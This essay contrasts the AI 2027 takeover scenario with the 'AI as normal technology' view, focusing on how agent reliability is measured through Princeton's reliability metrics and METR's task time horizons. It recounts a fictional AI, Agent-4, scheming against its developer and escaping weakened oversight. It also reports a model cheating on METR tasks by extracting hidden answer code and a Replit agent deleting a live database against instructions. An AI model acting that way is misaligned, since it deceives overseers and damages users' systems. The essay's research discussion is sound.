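# Capability versus reliability in AI takeover and diffusion scenarios

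## What do takeover and diffusion scenarios assume about AI reliability?

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society differ most sharply on speed. On the fast-takeover view, AI systems may soon carry out AI research themselves, improve very quickly as a result, and gain decisive power over human affairs within a few years. On the slow-diffusion view, AI will change the world over several decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did, because products, firms and laws take time to adjust. The two sides disagree about many things, including how governments will behave and whether intelligence far above the human level is possible. They also disagree about whether systems that can do a task will soon do it dependably, without supervision, in messy real conditions, which is something researchers can measure.

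### Capability and reliability

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. If someone asks to book a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros, a plain chatbot replies with advice, while an agent opens an airline's website, compares fares, types in the passenger's name and pays. To do this, the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that provides tools, memory and instructions (such as "ask before paying"). Developers measure how good the agent is by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred bookings on a mock airline site.

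Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. An agent that books a flight to Lisbon once, on a site its developers know well, has the capability. Reliability is how dependably a system does what it can do. A reliable agent gets the same result on repeated tries and still works when the airline redesigns its payment page. Its failures are foreseeable and minor, such as a delay of a few minutes rather than a non-refundable ticket in the wrong name.

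The difference between capability and reliability affects how much work people have to check. If an agent books trips correctly nine times in ten, a demonstration will usually go well, but a firm that uses it for a thousand trips will get about a hundred wrong bookings. Unless the agent flags the doubtful ones, somebody has to check all thousand, which uses up much of the labour the agent saved.

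### The storyline of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed account of the fast-takeover view (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The group offered it as a best guess. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, said in a podcast interview that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

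The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads its rivals by a few months and concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In mid-2025 the first agents can order food and add up spreadsheets, but they check with the user before buying and bungle enough tasks to become a running joke. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, so a week of research achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Agent-1 is still bad at long tasks, even simple ones, and the AI Futures Project likens it to a scatterbrained employee "who thrives under careful management". People make it reliable by splitting a day's work into smaller chunks. They play much the same role in January 2027, when Agent-2 triples the pace of research and every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs.

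In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, faster and more cheaply. The copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The scenario now begins to depend on unsupervised work being correct, since people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. By June the copies write, test and push code on their own, and research moves at ten times the pace it would without AI. The human staff spend most of their time trying to keep up with the results, but research would still slow by half without their judgement about which experiments to run.

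Kokotajlo and colleagues base this step on a trend and a training method. The trend comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. On coding tasks, the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 on. The group calculated that if the trend kept speeding up, AIs could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years. They would still fail one task in five. The group says it is highly uncertain about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, and its forecast allows separately for the gaps between METR's tasks and real work.

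The training method is iterated distillation and amplification. Engineers first use extra computing power to get better work out of an existing model, by letting it reason for longer, running many copies in parallel and keeping only the best answers. They then train a new model to reach the same results faster and with less computing power, and repeat the cycle. A process of this kind produced AlphaGo, the program that surpassed human players at Go. In language models, the method has worked mainly where the right answer is easy to verify, as in mathematics and coding. In the scenario, models become good enough by early 2027 at judging more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for OpenBrain to extend the method to many other tasks. If this assumption is wrong and the models judge such work badly, training rewards the wrong results, and models remain reliable only on tasks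 that somebody can check.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Roughly 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed and make a year of algorithmic progress every week. The company's staff can barely follow the work, and Agent-3, which they use to oversee Agent-4, is increasingly unable to follow it too. Agent-4 now also has to be reliable at choosing research directions, a skill the scenario describes as hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce. The last milestone, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, comes in December.

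The takeover scenario in AI 2027 requires an AI, Agent-4, that is extremely dependable at its work but not dependably honest or obedient. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow, checkable domain the training process could not distinguish honest claims from claims that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ends up with different aims from OpenBrain, the company that built it, and schemes against it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and AI systems eventually take control from people, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. A system that regularly failed at long plans would be unlikely to bring about the race ending, however hostile its aims.

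None of this requires AI to be dependable in hospitals, courts or ordinary firms. The acceleration happens inside one company, OpenBrain, which keeps Agent-2 and the full version of Agent-3 from the public. Bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the US Department of Defense's integration of AI in late 2026, but OpenBrain's research continues.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first stretch of the story with events. In February 2026 they put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace; a preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. At that rate, a development that the scenario places twelve months ahead takes sixteen. The aggregate covers a wide spread:

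- On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
- METR's time horizon at 80% success, the measure closest to reliability, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model. Against the curve they had originally displayed with the scenario, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66.
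- The boost that AI gives to AI research fell behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start.

They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that personal-assistant agents would struggle to win widespread use. By then Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. This grading is a self-assessment, though a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction is public. It also concerns the part of the story in which people still manage the agents closely, so a good score for 2025 is evidence about the trend lines, but only indirect evidence about the handover of unsupervised work in 2027.

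### AI as Normal Technology

The standard statement of the slow-diffusion view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. It appeared in April 2025, coincidentally twelve days after *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will arrive by the same slow route as those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

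The essay distinguishes four stages that are often grouped together as "AI progress". Invention yields new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, which may require new company structures, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits. A record benchmark score is progress in invention, but economic effects come only after the later stages.

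*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation of the essay he wrote with Kapoor, lists what the two call the capability-reliability gap among the limits on how fast AI methods become products. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' close reading of the essay, quotes their judgement that the gap has been "a major barrier to building useful AI 'agents'". Their main example is the self-driving car. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software, but this loop took more than two decades. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only about three hours of practice against itself to surpass every human at chess. Practice games cost almost nothing and end in a clear result, while mistakes on a public road can kill.

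In the published debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss agents that book travel. Such agents have to encounter real failures to learn from them. Developers must wait for those failures to accumulate, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider testing before release a weak substitute because developers cannot anticipate every condition of use. They cite a tool from the hospital-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had made. The case shows that test scores can be badly misleading.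 It is weaker evidence about how fast today's agents will improve, since the tool was a predictive model with a flawed input and did not act over many steps.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades partly for reasons other than reliability. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes have grave consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

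*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) adds that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. The slow-diffusion view therefore depends less on assumptions about reliability than *AI 2027* does. If agents became reliable next year, habits, organisations and law would still limit adoption, so the slow-diffusion view could still hold. The *AI 2027* scenario would be hard to sustain if agents continued to need careful management inside the AI companies themselves.

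Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, one of several replies. He thinks much depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in the guide that the bottlenecks lie outside the systems, so no improvement in technical design can remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

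The journalist Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he rejects the same calm about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, granting that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. An attacker may also need less reliability, because a criminal who can easily try a hundred times may need a tool to work only once, whereas a hospital needs one that works nearly every time.

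### Two claims that evidence could contradict

Each side's view of reliability is easy to put in a single testable sentence close to what it has written, though neither side has done so itself.

The fast claim is that once AI systems can do a kind of work, they will do it reliably and without supervision after a short lag, because the same training improves both capability and reliability and because AI labour speeds up the remaining engineering. Second Thoughts argues on this side's behalf that developers can train coding skill in the laboratory, and that a system that became superhuman at code might acquire general abilities that carry over to other fields without much feedback from use. *AI 2027* suggests how short the lag could be, with about fifteen months between the Agent-1 that needs careful management and the Agent-3 copies that push code on their own, or twenty months at 75% of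 the predicted pace. If the claim is right, consistency should rise along with benchmark scores, and gains in coding should soon extend to messier work. Several generations of models that scored higher but failed just as erratically would be strong evidence against it.

The slow claim is that reliability improves separately from capability and more slowly, through engineering for particular uses and experience in the real world. According to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that if capability and reliability are distinct, nobody should assume they will behave alike. If the slow claim is right, we should expect benchmark scores to rise before systems become dependable in use, each field to need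 its own period of trial, and companies to keep people involved long after the demonstrations impress. The claim would be doubtful if a general-purpose model, with no special engineering, proved dependable in a field where it had hardly been used before.

Much of the evidence for the slow claim describes current systems, and the size of today's gap between capability and reliability is weak evidence of its size in two years. Arachne distinguishes "unreliable now" from "will remain unreliable" and admits that nobody can defend the second with real confidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the gap exists and that adoption is slow, but argues that slow adoption is a characteristic of institutions, not of the technology they are adopting.

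The objection's main precedent is chess. In 1968 David Levy, a chess master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2, lost the rematch a year later, and then argued for two decades that a human and a computer together would beat the computer alone. By about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Levy was right about the machines of 1968, but the later forecasts still failed. Chess is a favourable case for the objection, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of every game immediately. Driving has no equivalent, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving.

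## What is reliability, and how is it measured apart from capability?

Most benchmarks sum up an agent in one figure, its accuracy, or the share of tasks it completes. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one is much more consistent than the other. Suppose two agents work through the same 100 refund requests every day, both with 80% accuracy. The fixed agent always gets the same 80 requests right and the same 20 wrong. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of getting any request right each time it tries.

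Two other measures separate the fixed agent from the erratic one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The agent's score on each measure is the average over all tasks. For the fixed agent, p is 1 on 80 requests and 0 on the other 20, so both scores are 80% for every k. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every request, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, which is above 99.9%, and its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, about 33%.

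A firm would usually prefer the fixed agent. Once the firm has learned which requests go wrong, it can send those to staff and leave the rest to the agent, whereas the erratic agent's mistakes could be anywhere. But if a program can easily recognise a correct result, the firm would prefer the erratic agent, because it can run that agent five times and keep an answer that passes. The training method in *AI 2027* similarly runs many copies of a model and keeps only the best answers.

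Current agents score considerably lower when every attempt has to succeed. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data, tested 18 models on routine enterprise tasks in its 2026 study *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 52% of the tasks in all five runs.

### Twelve metrics borrowed from safety engineering

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. To apply the definition, they have to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and where it will run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that none of this is clear for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, and it may encounter web pages and instructions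 that nobody listed in advance.

The six Princeton researchers, including the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, therefore offer a working substitute. They measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four properties that recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways. Their preprint appeared in February 2026. The final version, which appeared later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, contains twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

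Consistency is how similar repeated runs of the same task are. To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the share of successes, p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. With many runs per task, the fixed agent would score 1 and the erratic agent about 0.36. With only five, the erratic agent's score would average about 0.49, because small samples exaggerate agreement. Two other metrics compare the types of actions an agent takes in different runs and their order. Resource consistency compares the use of resources such as time and money. It equals e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its average, so an agent with a CV of 0.5 scores about 0.61.

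Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The three robustness metrics cover faults in the agent's tools, changes to the format of its data, and rewordings of a request that keep its meaning.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers sort tasks into bins by confidence and compute 1 − Σ (n/N) × |y − c|, where a bin holds n of the N tasks, with a success rate y and an average confidence c. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. To measure it, the researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate how often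 the success had the higher confidence; guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is now the confidence on a single task and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the erratic agent states 80% every time, it has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.84, but it has no discrimination, so its manager can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check.

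Safety, in this narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results, and is calculated as 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations). Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score because rare disasters barely change an average. An agent that did catastrophic harm on one task in a hundred would score 0.99. They prefer to treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint, with cases in mind like the Replit coding agent that deleted a live database against instructions. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the other three dimensions, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone.

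### What the tests found

The preprint covered 14 models and the final paper 15, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Those in the final paper came out between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton group tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The group used only the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

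Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times as a hurried user might, with typos and phrases like "latest census pls". In further runs, they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agent's tool calls, or changed formats, so that 14:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and had GPT-4o check the logs for broken rules.

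Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, has the newest results. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the least accurate agent to 80.0% for the most accurate, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent solves 74.6% of tasks. The newest model in the table dates from May 2026. The figures below come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

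| Model | Release | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

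Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eleven months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored almost 24 points higher on GAIA for accuracy but 0.04 higher for reliability. Google's smaller Flash models improved more, with reliability on τ-bench rising from 0.72 to 0.86 in thirteen months, halving the gap to a perfect score of 1. The Princeton group reports that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

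Outcome consistency is one of the weak points, though early reports made it look worse than it was. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, gave scores from 30% to 75%, but these came from a faulty formula. The formula divided the variance of a task's outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. It used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population and, for five runs, is a quarter larger than the variance actually observed. Every task with mixed results therefore came out at −0.25, which the program raised to 0, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three.

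The metric had become a count of the tasks on which all five runs agreed. An older table, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, shows this because every outcome score in it is a multiple of 1/26, such as 0.77 for 20 of 26 tasks. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the final paper uses (2p − 1)² instead. On the corrected scale, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

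Agents choose similar kinds of actions from one run to the next, but the order varies more. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem, but did not test this explanation separately.

Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats almost perfectly. Rewording the request did more harm, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 across the two benchmarks. The harm was greater on GAIA than on τ-bench. A slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to a different web search, while only a few sequences of actions make sense in τ-bench.

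Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination on GAIA has stagnated and in some cases worsened. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above guessing. The newer model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely, but is less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Higher accuracy may explain some of the fall, if the questions the model still gets wrong are the ones whose wrong answers look most convincing. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but from a very low level. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page records a score of 0.42 for that 2024 model, slightly worse than guessing.

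On safety, the newest models break markedly fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remain their most common violation in τ-bench.

### How strong is the evidence that reliability lags?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability have produced only small improvements in reliability. Two of them had argued that AI would diffuse slowly before they ran the experiments, so it matters that the group fixed its metrics in advance. The conclusion still depends heavily on how they built the overall score.

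Reliability scores have less room to rise than accuracy because they start higher. The weakest agent on the dashboard fails 83% of its tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because consistent failure counts as consistency. On GAIA, an agent that solves 12.9% of the questions has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as one that solves 79.2%. The difference between the gains in accuracy and reliability is smaller when each is measured by how far it falls short of a perfect score. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, the failure rate drops from 83% to 25%, and the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13.

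Metrics near their maximum of 1.00 flatten the trend further because they have little room to improve. The fault test may also have been too easy. In the procedure as printed in the paper, the fault-injecting program retries a failed call up to three times on the agent's behalf, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. About one fault in ten survives all three retries, so an agent would meet an error on roughly 2% of its calls, not 20%.

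The overall score is also less independent of accuracy than its designers intended. Across the 15 agents, their correlation is about 0.92. Predictability accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference between the top and bottom of the table, and the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy once an agent is right more than half the time. An agent that gives its true average success rate as its confidence on every task, without distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones, gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time.

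Outcome consistency is a better test of the slow claim, because its correlation with accuracy is only about 0.43. Agents that solve between 28% and 71% of tasks score between 0.55 and 0.73 on consistency, with no clear upward trend, but the four most accurate agents all score above 0.80. We would expect this rise if the fast claim were true, but part of it occurs because an agent that succeeds at most tasks has less room to vary. Results from models that solve 90% or 95% of these tasks would test the two claims better than the current table does.

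A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the work but objected that its equal weights suit no application in particular. A bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about uneven running costs. Consistency of results and consistency of running costs each count for one ninth of the overall score. The reviewer also asked whether some of the metrics overlap, which would count the same quality more than once. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different set of statistics for comparing an agent's outputs and actions when the wording of a task changes.

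The confidence measure is also open to question, because the researchers asked each agent how sure it was, and a different question might draw out better information. They reply that ordinary users of commercial models can't see the models' internal signals, and that alternatives such as using a second model as a judge add cost and delay. Their results therefore describe what a typical customer can learn from an agent, and its developer may be able to learn more.

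The evidence is also narrow because it comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A single task makes up almost 4% of the τ-bench subset. While preparing the final version, the group discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in an input file or on public websites, and it closed those routes. The leaks may have inflated accuracy in the preprint. The experiments give good evidence that agents in mid-2026 were still inconsistent on tasks they could do and poor at flagging their own failures, but weaker evidence that reliability improves more slowly than capability as a general rule.

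### Counting in nines

In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they do not expect the reliability score to keep rising in a straight line. If it did, agents would reach 100% in about three years. They raise this possibility as a more basic objection to their own view, since reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly.

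Engineers express such cuts in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines and fails once in a hundred uses. Three nines, or 99.9%, means one failure in a thousand, and five nines means one in 100,000. METR's time horizon at 80% success allows one failure in five, which is short of a single nine. An agent with 80% accuracy would have to cut its failures by a factor of 200 to reach three nines. By comparison, the least accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard fails about four times as often as the most accurate.

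Even if every nine is equally hard, diffusion could be slow or fast, depending on how long each nine takes. If each takes five years, people will need to check agents' work for a long time. If AI labour cuts this to six months, agents could reach three nines within the timescale of *AI 2027*. The Princeton experiments cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because none of the agents has reached even one nine of accuracy on these benchmarks.

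How accurate an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone checks its work. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to a programmer who reads each suggestion. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding tools spread despite their errors. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds on its own and failed unpredictably. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think accuracy would have to reach three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) before how the agent failed in the remaining cases stopped mattering, and they do not believe that agents built on language models are on track for this.

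Safety-critical industries set much stricter limits on their worst failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues give a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for the highest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems. These targets are not directly comparable with an agent's accuracy, because they cover only the most serious failures and aviation counts them per flight hour, not per task. A refund agent could make far more mistakes than these targets allow and still be worth using if the mistakes were small and easy to reverse.

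Proving that an agent has several nines of reliability also takes far more testing than these benchmarks allow. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The answer key also has to be as dependable as the agent, but nearly half of the original τ-bench airline tasks contained errors.

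## What do task time horizons show about dependable work?

The Princeton experiments cover about two years of models on two fixed sets of tasks. METR's record of time horizons goes back to models from 2019 and includes horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. This makes it a useful test of the claim that reliability improves more slowly than capability. If the claim is right, the 80% horizon should grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, and the gap between them should widen. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

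### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files, which takes a person three seconds. Another, which takes about an hour, is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another and write a program that applies them. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

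Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

Each agent then attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

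success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives 80% success, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do whatever an employee does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the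 method on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

People are not fully reliable at these tasks either. In the two task sets that contain the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds half the time on such work is therefore closer to skilled newcomers than 50% suggests.

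A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always completes half the tasks or that it completes every task half the time, like the fixed and erratic agents in the refund example. GPT-5, whose time horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, was between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, its pass^5 is about 34%, compared with 3% for a purely erratic agent with the same average.

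*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curve would predict about 60% if every attempt were independent. Failing a task on every attempt usually reflects a limit of capability, so the 80% horizon measures capability as well as reliability. An agent could lengthen it by learning to do more kinds of task, without becoming more consistent at the tasks it could already do.

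### From one hour to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, the best models had reached about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger version of the test with 228 tasks. On the new version the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. Since 2024 alone, it had doubled every 89 days. Part of the difference between the old and new tests came from the choice of tasks, because the estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The new test was also weak on long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

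The best models soon reached the limits of this test. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra did not take the exact number literally but thought the forecast had been much too conservative. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

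In its predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure (its usual practice), about 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because someone still has to find and redo the work in which the agent cheated.

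*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's position in November. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months works out to a doubling every 4.2 months, though the two figures come from different tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up in the same way.

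### Is the gap between 50% and 80% widening?

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the two grew at almost the same rate. Their doubling times were 204 and 207 days, a difference well within the margin of error. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects figures from METR's reports, and they fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6. GPT-5's horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5.

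Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to break the pattern. In February 2026, METR estimated its time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%, a ratio of almost 14. If the change were real, it would be strong evidence for the slow claim, because the model would sometimes succeed at far longer tasks than earlier models but be dependable only on slightly longer ones.

Much of the change appears to come from the statistics. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analysis by Alexander Barry, first describes a mistake that METR had recently corrected. METR's software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 12 hours and reduced the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons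 to less than 12.

The logistic curve causes a larger distortion. It predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Fitting those few failures flattens the whole curve, including the part that describes tasks of several hours. Barry tested this by counting every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio between the two horizons dropped to less than 4.5, back within the range of the 2025 paper.

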